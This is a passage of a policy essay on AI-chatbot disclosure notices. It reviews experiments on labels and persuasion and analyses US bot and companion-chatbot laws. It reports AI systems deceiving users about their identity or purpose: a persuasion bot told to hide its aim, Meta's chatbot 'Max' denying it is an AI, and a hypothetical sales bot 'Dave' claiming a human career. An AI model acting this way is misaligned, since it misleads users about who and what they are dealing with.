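In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested the kind of notice the EU now requires. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, days before the EU duty took effect. Each of 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot about one of 60 policy issues and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The bot argued for the policy with facts and evidence, and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

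All participants used the same chatbot, and only the notice varied. One group saw a plain chat window. Another first saw a card, for at least ten seconds, with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their chat partner was not a person. A banner then repeated the message throughout the chat. The last group saw the same card with an added warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, plus the position it would argue for and the text of the instructions.

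Support rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label, and 6.3 points when the card also disclosed the chatbot's purpose. After adjusting for initial support, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate the effect of the label alone at 0.06 points, and their data make an effect of more than about two points in either direction unlikely. The label also did not make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot or more manipulated by it.

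Participants noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it on its own remembered it. It probably failed because almost everyone would have known they were talking to an AI without it. When the researchers asked participants whom they had talked to, 98% of the unlabelled group and 99% of each of the other groups chose an AI chatbot.

In the unlabelled group, 29.5% also remembered seeing an AI label, although none had appeared. Some of the people who correctly remembered the label might therefore have been guessing, but the gap between the groups is much too large for guessing alone to explain. The false memories matter more for enforcement, because a regulator who asked customers whether a company had shown them a notice could expect many to say yes when it had not.

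The experiment used one model and one style of argument, on issues that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose because people had changed their minds about them in earlier research. Participants also had to stay for at least two exchanges, so the results do not show whether a label makes people leave the chat. Because someone who reaches a chat window through an online survey expects software, the results are good evidence about chatbots that people recognise but weak evidence about phone calls or dating profiles.

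### Users who are mistaken

A label can correct more mistaken beliefs when readers cannot tell who wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Among readers without a label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure.

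The AI label must have changed many readers' beliefs about who wrote the message, because 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. But it did not change how much the message persuaded them. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the groups with an AI label and no label differed by only about a tenth of a point. Among older readers, though, support rose about three points less with an AI label than with a human one. So many readers can be wrong about who wrote a message without it making much difference to their views, at least for a factual argument about a policy that few people have strong views on.

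*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for conversations. A chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" descriptions. *Just the Facts* (2026) offers an explanation, since it found that larger changes of mind were associated with factual argument rather than rapport or appeals to empathy. If people are persuaded mainly by facts, it should not matter much who presents them.

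This is a weaker test of mistaken identity than it looks, because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards. Another 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The results did not change when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got the opposite result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Among their 554 participants, who had negative attitudes to the vaccine, people who knew they were debating an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in the theory, while people who believed they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost about 13. The researchers had predicted the AI would do better because it would seem more neutral, but participants thought the supposed human was more neutral.

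Ballot and colleagues tried to make the human believable with delayed replies, occasional spelling mistakes and sessions only during office hours. They also excluded 87 people who doubted the story, which may have left the most trusting participants in that group. The results may differ from those of the earlier experiment because people care more about the source of advice on their health, or because people had become warier of AI by the later date. Since the two experiments differ in both subject and date, comparing them can't separate these explanations.

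Older findings are just as mixed. The 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one experiment in which AI labels made arguments less persuasive and another in which they made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality. Labels seem to reduce persuasion in some settings, but nobody can yet reliably predict which ones.

It is also unclear whether less persuasion is good for the user, because a notice about identity seems to weaken good and bad advice alike. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who were mistaken about their partner's identity gave up more of a false belief, so a truthful notice would have left them worse informed. But the same notice would protect them from a bot selling a fake cure.

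### Sales calls and cooperation

*Machines versus Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest effect. In its experiment, more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers thought the disclosed bot knew less and cared less, although it was just as competent. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss.

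The customers' beliefs clearly affected what they did, which is what the FTC's materiality test requires. It is harder to say whether the notice helped them. Hanging up was a loss for customers who would have been glad of the loan, but it was what those who dislike discussing their finances with a machine wanted. The late notice suits the seller better than the customer, who has already described her finances by the time she hears it.

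More recent results suggest a smaller penalty. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* found that Chinese truck drivers were about 11% less likely to respond when a voice bot disclosed that it was a bot, and that adding human-sounding "ums" could offset the loss even with disclosure. A company can therefore comply with a disclosure duty and recover some of the lost business by making the voice sound more human. The earlier experiment measured purchases and this one measured responses, so the gap between 80% and 11% doesn't show how far attitudes have shifted.

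Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports that an AI sales agent that said it was an AI did as well as human staff on 20 websites. Of the visitors who engaged with the AI agent, 11.26% bought something or became a customer lead, compared with 11.20% for the human staff. The company that sells the agent ran the study, and no visitors were shown an agent that hid being an AI, so the study cannot measure how disclosure affected sales. Visitors who dislike bots may also have ignored the AI chat, in which case the 11.26% excludes them. The study does show that a disclosed bot can sell well to people who choose to talk to it.

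Economists have studied the same question with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if both betray. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds against a person or a bot. The researchers misled half of the players about which it was. Bots that passed as human drew more cooperation than real people did. Players cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought they were playing a bot, which wiped out the bots' advantage. Telling another 190 players that they would do better to treat the bot as human made no difference.

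Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people might sensibly agree to some concealment, as orchestras do when musicians audition behind a screen. But a bot cannot ask a particular user for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot, so the public would have to agree on a general policy in advance. A legislature that exempts some bots from disclosure in effect makes that choice for the public.

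*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) found that the penalty persisted with language models. In this experiment, ChatGPT sometimes made decisions for a real person, who received the winnings. When players knew that ChatGPT was deciding, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and trust in a separate game fell from 74% to 62%. However, players who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding behaved much as they did towards a person. If customers who "cannot tell" who is answering also act as though they are talking to a human, a notice may affect their conduct as much as that of customers who mistake the AI for a human.

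Conversation may remove people's reluctance to cooperate with a partner they know is AI. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated game, most of them against a bot they knew was AI. Cooperation with the bot rose from 49% to 84% when players could chat with it once beforehand. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated with the bot at least as much as with a person. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports similar evidence for groups, where partners' behaviour predicted cooperation and the labels "human" and "AI" did not.

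Disclosure can also help people learn how bots behave. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people, in which players chose partners from a mixture of humans and bots. The bots were more generous, but when their identity was hidden, players attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and the humans' behaviour to bots. When the researchers disclosed which partners were bots, players at first chose the bots less often but later came to prefer them. An experiment with a single call or conversation would show only the initial aversion.

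### Disclosing the purpose

In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, a notice describing what the chatbot was trying to do halved persuasion overall and weakened it on all 60 issues. Participants who saw the notice argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly, though they weren't significantly angrier. The notice disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

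Disclosing a chatbot's commercial purpose did little to change users' choices in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Across two experiments, 2,012 regular readers each chose an eBook from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Only 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page chose a sponsored title, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote those titles. When the chatbot came with a warning at the start and a "Sponsored" label beside each sponsored title, 55.5% still chose one, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

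When Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment afterwards and let people swap their book for a dollar, about 5 percentage points fewer kept it, which suggests that some shoppers mind paid promotion even when they like the look of the book. The drop was the same among people who had seen the warning, although the explanation should have surprised them less if they had taken the warning in. The contrast with the policy experiment suggests that a purpose notice has to be specific, although the tasks differ too much to be sure.

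Purpose notices can also affect how people see other chatbots. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who came to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive, but also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. Operators can also write dishonest notices, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want the notices to be binding and open to audit.

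A duty to disclose purpose would need its own trigger, and the natural one would be that the operator has instructed or trained the system to change what users think or buy. Neither users mistaking a bot for a human nor its running on generative AI shows whether it is meant to persuade them. An inspector could check the operator's records for such instructions or training, so this trigger would keep much of the certainty that advocates of a capability trigger want.

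### Repeated reminders and notice fatigue

Reminders like New York's, which appear every three hours, go to users who have already seen a notice. There seems to be very little direct evidence about how these reminders affect them. The experiments above mostly tested one notice in one sitting, with people who had no relationship with the system.

Reminders may help because users can forget during a long conversation that they are talking to software, particularly if the chatbot keeps talking about its feelings. A reminder might also give the user a reason to stop for the night. The case against them is that a lonely user already knows her companion is software, and the reminder interrupts a comforting conversation to tell her that nobody is there. She might feel ashamed, or move to an app with no reminders and weaker safeguards. A timed reminder could also appear while she is describing suicidal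 thoughts, when a message about the software's limits might feel like rejection.

Anwar and Georgalos cite related research that supports the worry. In it, a reply that made people feel heard lost part of its effect once they knew that an AI had written it. But a companion user already knows she is talking to an AI, so a reminder might do nothing, or it might spoil a comfort that depends on not thinking about the question. An experiment could randomly assign consenting companion users to a single notice or to regular reminders, then track their loneliness, distress and hours of use for several months. Until then, legislators who want reminders could at least let operators postpone one during a crisis and refer the user to help first.

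Evidence on notice fatigue is also limited. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their purpose notice may lose its effect as people get used to it, but they showed it only once. Their recall figures suggest that people remember less of a longer notice. Nearly everyone remembered the short AI label, but only 79.1% of those who saw the longer notice remembered being told about its purpose. Experience with cookie banners makes it plausible that people stop reading notices that appear everywhere, and AI labels are probably no exception.

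### A rule for deciding when a notice is worthwhile

A simple rule combines these findings by requiring a notice when p × h × e is greater than c, where p is the share of users who would otherwise be mistaken, h is the harm the mistake does to each of them, e is the share of those mistakes the notice corrects, and c is the notice's burden per user. The left side is the average harm prevented per user. The burden falls on everyone who sees the notice, including those who were never mistaken.

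Suppose a notice costs each user £0.05 in attention and irritation, counted as one unit (c = 1). If a mistake costs the user £1 (h = 20) and the notice corrects 90% of mistakes (e = 0.9), the notice is worthwhile when p is more than 1 ÷ (20 × 0.9), or about 5.6%. The table applies this rule to invented cases, all with h = 20.

| Case | p | e | c | p × h × e | Require a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
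| Chat window that nearly everyone recognises as AI | 2% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| Cold call with a convincing voice | 50% | 0.9 | 1 | 9 | Yes |
| Second notice during the same call | 5% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | No |
| Support chat | 10% | 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Support chat, users tired of notices | 10% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Recognisable chat window, one line of small text | 2% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | Yes |

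The second notice fails because the first has already corrected nine mistakes in ten, leaving only 5% of callers mistaken. It would pass if callers became mistaken again during the call. The case of the tired users shows how a notice on one product can make a notice on another less useful. If labels on code assistants and games teach people to ignore labels, e falls for the support chat too, although its operator has done nothing wrong.

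The experiments give rough values for two of the quantities. The 2% is close to the share of users who failed to identify the policy chatbot as AI when it had no label, and an e of 0.9 is close to the share of readers who accepted the label in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. The harm, h, is much less certain. Being mistaken about the author seems to have made almost no difference to readers' attitudes to the four policies, so h was close to zero, and the effect on attitudes would not justify a notice even with 39% of readers mistaken. In the COVID-19 experiment, h was arguably negative, since the mistake left people better informed.

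The cost, c, depends partly on a judgment about whether to count lost sales. If they count, the sales-call experiment implies an enormous cost, but most of them should not count if a customer is entitled to refuse to deal with a machine.

The same rule can assess a notice about purpose. When the chatbot promoted books without a label, only 22.3% of shoppers noticed any bias, so p was about 78%. The warning and label removed roughly 15% of the extra sponsored choices. With h = 20 and c = 1, the benefit is 0.78 × 20 × 0.15, or about 2.3, which exceeds c, so the notice passes despite its weak effect. But the true effect may have been zero, in which case no value of p could justify the notice.

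### The triggers under the rule

A perception trigger requires an estimate of p and leaves the other quantities implicit in its wording. A rule that applies where an ordinary person *would* be mistaken probably requires p to be near half, while an obviousness exception requires a notice even when p is much lower. With h = 20, the break-even value of p is 5.6%, which favours the obviousness exception. With h = 2, it is about 56%, which favours the "would" wording. Choosing between them is therefore partly a judgement about how much harm a mistake does. The FTC's materiality condition also requires h to be above zero.

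A disclosure rule triggered by capability makes one assumption about p for a whole class of systems instead of estimating p for each service. The assumption fails where p varies widely within the class, as it did in the Turing tests when the same model was given different instructions.

An origin trigger makes sense if c is close to zero. At c = 0.1, the break-even share is about 0.6%, so nearly any risk of a mistake would justify a notice. A value that low may be right for a line of text on a website, but it seems much less likely for a spoken announcement or repeated interruptions, especially once we count their effect on people's attention to other notices.

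A disclosure rule that applies to AI companions because of their function covers systems where the potential harm is large. But the rule counts only harm that comes from mistaking the AI for a human. If almost no companion users make that mistake, the expected harm from it is near zero, however badly the relationship may end.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule excludes only the identity notice for companion users. Other measures, such as a crisis protocol or a limit on what the chatbot may claim about itself, would each need a separate estimate of the harm they prevent and the burdens they impose.

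Users who are easier to fool or have more to lose are also easy to miss in an average. A service might have p = 2% overall but p = 30% among its few users over 80. For those users, the product would be 0.3 × 20 × 0.9, or 5.4. The operator could give them a notice if it knew who they were. If it doesn't, the legislature has to decide whether the benefit to them justifies a notice for everyone, and the rule gives their interests no extra weight.

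The rule also leaves out harm to people who were not on the call. After several minutes with "Daniel", the AI estate agent described by the ADM+S Centre, a person may be slower to trust the next stranger who rings, even a nurse with test results. Listeners in the scam-call study already mistook more than half of the human callers for machines. If each uncorrected mistake does another 40 units of harm to other people through lost trust, the break-even share falls from 5.6% to about 1.9%, and the chat window with p = 2% narrowly qualifies for a notice. Nobody has measured this harm. If it is large, it supports a broader duty for calls and private messages, where people have few other clues about who is contacting them, than for a chat window on a company's own website.

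## American bot and chatbot laws since 2018

A disclosure trigger is useful only if operators can apply it and prosecutors can prove a breach. American states have tried most kinds of trigger since 2018, when California passed the country's first bot law. Their statutes show a great deal about drafting a trigger but, so far, very little about enforcing one.

### California's 2018 law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), usually called SB 1001, has applied since 1 July 2019. It makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California if four conditions hold:

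1. The bot is an automated online account, and "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts are not the result of a person.
2. Whoever uses the bot intends to mislead the other person about its artificial identity.
3. They do so in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
4. The aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

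Even then, the person using the bot is not liable if they disclose clearly and conspicuously that it is a bot. The law firm Cooley points out that SB 1001 therefore does not require disclosure. A business that does not disclose its bot breaks this law only if it also meets all four conditions. A business that does disclose could still face a claim under other laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law.

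The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. Suppose a furniture shop's chat window introduces "Dave", a language model instructed to say that he has worked there for six years. Dave recommends a $900 sofa and the customer buys it. The account is automated, a sale follows, and the invented career is good evidence that the shop meant to mislead customers about what Dave is. But if everything Dave said about the sofa was true, the shop may have lied only about who was speaking. A court could treat the claim about his six years there as part of the content, but SB 1001 lists identity and content separately, which suggests that a lie about identity alone isn't enough.

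The first condition is an origin test with a threshold that the law does not specify. ABTL (2019), a publication for business trial lawyers, gives the example of a customer-service account where software collects some details and an employee then takes over. Consumers Union (2018), then the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, opposed the bill largely because of this condition. It argued that people still run most fraudulent accounts with some help from software, such as one person managing 100 accounts full-time. Such accounts could fall outside the law no matter how many people they fool.

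One advantage of SB 1001's origin test is that the legislature has not had to update it for generative AI. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, observes that the law identifies a bot by its outward appearance and not by the nature of its software. The definition therefore covers both keyword scripts and current language models.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) warned that the words "intent" and "knowingly" would make the law harder for a prosecutor or plaintiff to use. Language models may have made intent somewhat easier to prove, because operators usually give them written instructions. A prompt that tells a sales bot never to admit to being AI is very clear evidence of intent. A prompt that reads "You are Dave, a friendly sales assistant" is much weaker evidence, since the operator may only have wanted a pleasant tone. A prosecutor would also need an investigation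 to obtain the prompt.

The fourth condition leaves out many conversations in which a person might most want to know whether they are talking to a bot. A bot that handles a refund, takes a medical history or listens to someone's marital troubles is not obviously selling anything or seeking a vote. A companion app that urges its user to renew a subscription might meet the condition.

SB 1001's prohibition applies on any public-facing website or app, so the furniture shop's small size does not exempt it. Some lawyers have read the law too narrowly. ABTL reported that it covers only bots on social media platforms with at least 10 million users, which would exempt bots on retail websites. That figure appears only in the definition of "online platform", a term that matters only to a clause relieving web hosts and other service providers of any duty.

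### Disclosure as a defence

Under SB 1001, a label might protect a company even if its chatbot denies being an AI. In 2025 the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a *WIRED* report on chatbots that Meta had modelled on celebrities. Each carried the words "AI by Meta" and a disclaimer that AI generated the messages. When *WIRED* asked one of them, a chef named Max, whether it was an AI, it said it was "the real deal" and kept denying it was an AI. If Max had been selling kitchen knives, Meta could have argued that the label was a complete defence. A court might still have found that a label the chatbot contradicts was not "reasonably designed to inform" anyone, but the law does not address the point directly.

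The March 2018 draft of the bill was much stronger than the final law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), the draft would have prohibited anyone from using an undisclosed bot to intentionally mislead people, without limiting the ban to sales or votes. It would also have made online platforms let users report violations, respond to the reports quickly and send regular figures to the attorney general. The final law dropped the reporting system. That may have mattered as much as narrowing the prohibition, because people fooled by a bot usually do not know it, and a platform is much better placed to notice.

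### Seven years without a known case

There appears to be no prosecution, penalty or court ruling under SB 1001 on the public record. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and the Senate Judiciary Committee both analysed the law in 2025 when they considered expanding it. Neither analysis mentions a case, although a successful or failed prosecution would have been relevant. This doesn't rule out an unpublished settlement, or a lawsuit that cited SB 1001 alongside other claims.

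One likely reason is that SB 1001 names no enforcer, sets no penalty, and gives individuals no right to sue under it. Stricke (2020) reports in *People v. Robots* that most criticism of the law concerned this gap, and describes ways around it. Prosecutors can use the Unfair Competition Law, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs may be able to use the same law to recover their money or stop the conduct, and Stricke adds the possibility of suing for fraudulent deceit. Stricke expects such claims to do best against commercial bots. To sue the anonymous owner of a political bot, a plaintiff must first persuade a court to unmask the owner, which raises free-speech problems.

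These routes make the law usable, but it still adds little to ordinary consumer fraud law. Anyone who can prove that a business used a bot to knowingly deceive customers about the content of a message in order to sell them something can probably prove consumer fraud without showing that the account was automated. Consumers Union similarly noted before the law passed that existing laws on deceptive practices might already cover much of the activity. The federal case against JDI Dating over its computer-generated admirers did not rely on a bot law. SB 1001 would add most in cases where a business hides a bot but is otherwise truthful, but its third condition probably excludes those cases.

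A free-speech defence would also be awkward for a defendant. *I Smell a Bot* points out that someone who claims a bot's messages as their own protected speech may have to admit to controlling the bot, which helps prove that they meant to mislead. So the absence of cases does not show that defendants would have won with this defence.

The law may also have worked quietly, by prompting businesses to label their bots. The Assembly committee reported in 2025 that the industry standard for customer-service bots and large language models was to disclose that they were artificial. But companies might have adopted that standard without any law, and no study seems to have compared labelling in California before and after July 2019. Given the law's conditions, it is more likely that prosecutors found little use for it.

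### AB 410 and the change of definition

AB 410 would have created a disclosure duty in California that did not depend on intent. The February 2025 version prohibited the use of any undisclosed bot. The March version replaced this ban with the three duties described earlier and placed them on the bot itself. The April version moved them to the person using the bot, because software cannot be fined.

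The April version also changed what counts as a bot. Earlier drafts covered accounts whose posts were not the result of a human being or were the result of generative AI. Oakland Privacy, the group behind the surveillance-alert bot, asked the legislature to delete the second half. It argued that the first half already covered generative AI, so adding the second implied that a generative system might be a person. The final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), deleted the first half instead. It covers an account or application "that a reasonable person could believe is a human being" and whose posts are substantially all the output of generative AI.

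The bill thus replaced the origin test with a capability test and a perception test, and a bot had to meet both. It appears to have kept the 2018 prohibition beside the new duties, with the new definition governing both. If so, the state's bot law would no longer have covered a dating site that used scripted messages to trick Californians into subscribing, even if prosecutors could prove that the site meant to deceive them. The committee analyses do not discuss this consequence. Ordinary consumer law would still have applied.

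According to LegiScan, the bill passed the Assembly by 77 to 2 on 3 June 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 13 to 0 in July. On 18 August the Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on its suspense file, a list of bills set aside so that the committee can weigh their costs together, and on 29 August the committee held it there.

The public record gives no reason for the bill's failure, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis covers only cost. The committee warned of unknown but potentially significant costs if prosecutors brought new cases, at about $10,500 per eight-hour court day, while the state's Department of Justice expected no significant impact from this bill alone. Because the committee judged the bill on its cost and never publicly discussed the definition, the bill's failure is poor evidence that legislators disliked the combined trigger. Within about a year,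 California enacted a similar combination for large businesses.

### Maine and Colorado

Maine's 2025 law removes most of what made SB 1001 hard to use. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the business intended to deceive anyone, that a message was otherwise false, or that the software works in a particular way. The furniture shop would probably need a notice in Maine, because a reasonable consumer may well mistake Dave for a person. Anna, the help window with a photograph and fixed answers, might need one too.

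Like every rule triggered only by perception, Maine's requires someone to establish what reasonable consumers believe. This is easy in Dave's case, since he claims to have a career, but a business using a plain chat window headed "Support" may not know the answer until a court decides.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that deploy AI systems to consumers to disclose the AI to each consumer, unless it would be obvious to a reasonable person, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The rule combined a capability trigger with an obviousness exception, much like the EU's, and covered far more than chatbots that sustain relationships.

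The 2024 rule may no longer stand in that form. Colorado has since enacted a law on automated decision-making technology and a separate chatbot law, the Chatbot Safety Act, so older summaries that describe a general disclosure duty need checking against the current code. The chatbot law does not replace a general duty, because it exempts business uses like a bank's support bot, which a general rule would cover.

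### California's customer-service law

AB 1609, which became law on 28 September 2026, is a clearer example of the combined approach. It applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue (CalMatters, *AB 1609*, 2026). It defines a customer-service chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and that a business uses for customer service or support. The business must clearly disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person is likely to be misled into believing that it is. The notice must be in the same medium as the conversation, so a caller must hear it, and a notice on a web page is not enough.

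The law also forbids large businesses from representing their chatbots as human, whether or not anyone would believe it. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one, but individuals cannot sue.

Most of the bill changed on its way through the legislature. An early version covered any operator of a customer-service chatbot available in California and gave customers a right to reach a person within 5 minutes. Later versions covered only large businesses and extended the time to 15 minutes. Penalties at first required a "pattern or practice" of violations, but the final law dropped that condition. Throughout, the notice requirement depended on whether a reasonable person would be misled. Legislators and lobbyists evidently cared more about hold times and company size than about when notice was required.

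The right to reach a person may help customers more than the notice does. A customer who dislikes bots gains little from learning that she is talking to one if she can't talk to anyone else. Under AB 1609, she can ask for a human agent during business hours, and the business must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. This right does not depend on whether she thought the bot was human, so it also helps customers who recognised the bot immediately.

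Two parts of AB 1609's wording may cause trouble. Whether a reply is "human-like" depends on how it strikes people, so the definition of the system depends partly on perception, and an engineer cannot settle the question from the software alone. "Likely to be misled" also sounds like a higher standard than AB 410's "could believe". A company whose tests showed that 15% of customers took its chatbot for a person could argue that a reasonable person is not *likely* to be misled. A prosecutor could cite the FTC's significant-minority rule in response, but AB 1609 does not specify whether that rule applies.

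A hospital is exempt when it communicates about care, appointments or billing, though patients may mind talking to a machine without being told more on those subjects than about a parcel delivery. Utah, by contrast, treats collecting health data as a high-risk use of AI and requires people in licensed occupations to disclose it.

The table applies the four texts to the six earlier cases and to Dave, assuming his shop belongs to a large chain. It shows whether the operator would break the law by giving no notice beyond any label already described.

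| Case | SB 1001 (2018) | AB 410 (not enacted) | Maine (2025) | AB 1609 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna | Only with intent to deceive | No | Perhaps | No |
| 2. Keyword bot | Only with intent to deceive | No | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| 3. Call to the dentist | Unlikely | Perhaps | No | No |
| 4. Code assistant | No | No | No | No |
| 5. Labelled companion | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Reviewed email | No | No | No | No |
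| 7. Dave | Only with intent to deceive about content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The call to the dentist is the least satisfactory result. The receptionist is probably the most misled person in the table's examples, but legislators wrote most of these laws for buyers, and she is not buying anything. AB 410 would have protected her only if a telephone agent counted as an "online" application.

### The companion chatbot laws

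Tobey and colleagues report that, of the twelve state laws on companion chatbots, those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect and the other nine take effect in 2027. All but Hawaii's exempt chatbots used for business purposes or for narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game.

Most of these laws define the systems they cover by what those systems do, and seven of the twelve then require a notice only if a test of user perception is met. The table covers six of the laws and relies on lawyers' comparisons of the statutes.

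| State | In effect | Chatbots covered | When the operator must give notice | Another notable duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | Designed to simulate a lasting relationship | Always, at the start and every three hours | Refer users at risk of self-harm to crisis services |
| California | Yes | Able to sustain a relationship | If a reasonable person would be misled | Warn that companions may not suit some minors |
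| Oregon | 2027 | Designed to simulate a relationship | If a reasonable person would be misled | Use clinical best practice to help users who remain suicidal |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Able to sustain a relationship | Always | Stop the chatbot claiming to be human to any user |
| Colorado | 2027 | Simulates human conversation | Always | Make reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Lawyers disagree | If a reasonable person would be misled | Keep minors away from bots foreseeably capable of listed harms |

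Connecticut's law shows how hard these definitions are to classify. Tobey and colleagues place it among the broad laws, which cover any bot that simulates human conversation and interaction. Eichen and Leong, in the comparison cited earlier, place it among those covering chatbots that can sustain a relationship. The definition may contain both ideas. But if specialists disagree about the law's scope, a company with a general-purpose assistant cannot be sure whether it is covered, and the capability trigger largely lacks the certainty that is supposed to be its main advantage.

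California's companion law, SB 243, has the same problem. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* expects continuing uncertainty about which products are in scope, particularly general-purpose ones. Someone may use a general assistant for spreadsheets at work and talk to it about her divorce in the evening. A definition based on the system's capabilities covers both uses, while one based on its design may cover neither.

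### Minors and reminders

Several states drop the perception test when the user is a child. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires operators to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, whatever those users believe, and to remind them at least every three hours. Adults get the notice only if a reasonable person would be misled. New York requires the three-hour reminder for all users, regardless of age.

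Treating children differently makes sense if they are more likely to forget what they are talking to, or if their mistakes do more harm. But nobody has shown that a reminder every three hours suits a thirteen-year-old better than one every hour or every day, or that it changes her behavior. A child who uses a companion for forty minutes each night will never see the second notice.

A rule for minors also requires the operator to know who is a minor. Operators cannot observe a user's age or beliefs, so most of the companion laws apply the duties only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a child. Colorado and Georgia also require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of access to sexually explicit features.

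California has now gone further. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). It was one of several chatbot bills he had signed by the middle of that month, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* reports that the new requirements for companion chatbots available to children also include documented risk assessments, limits on advertising and the use of data, and default settings that only a parent can change.

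SB 1119 could make the perception test for adults much less important, because an operator that would rather not check identity documents may treat every user as a child. If it then gives everyone the notice that minors must receive, its adult users in California will see a notice whether or not a reasonable person would be misled. For those users, the result would be close to New York's rule, even though the law would still contain a perception trigger.

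### Enforcement, lawsuits and rulemaking

The newer laws name an enforcer, which SB 1001 does not, and some let users sue. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that under SB 243 individuals can seek damages of at least $1,000, a court order, and legal fees. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) identifies a similar right to statutory damages in Oregon and Washington, and predicts that it will lead to more lawsuits and perhaps more careful compliance.

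A right to sue probably affects the two kinds of trigger differently. In Washington, a missing notice is itself a breach, so a plaintiff mainly needs a record of the conversation. In Oregon and California, the plaintiff must also show that a reasonable person would have been misled, which the operator can contest. But if 20,000 users could each claim $1,000, a company that guessed wrong about whether a reasonable person would be misled would face up to $20 million in claims. Displaying a notice costs almost nothing, so most companies will presumably do it. A perception test backed by heavy damages may therefore lead to nearly universal notices on the products it covers, and matter only to operators who believe a notice would spoil the product.

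No enforcement action over a missing notice under the companion laws has attracted attention so far. Little can be concluded from this, because nine of the twelve laws are not yet in effect and the oldest is only thirteen months old. Attorneys general and private plaintiffs have been filing chatbot cases, but Tobey and colleagues describe these as allegations that chatbots caused self-harm, violence or emotional dependency. Whether the chatbot was properly labelled is at most a side issue in these cases.

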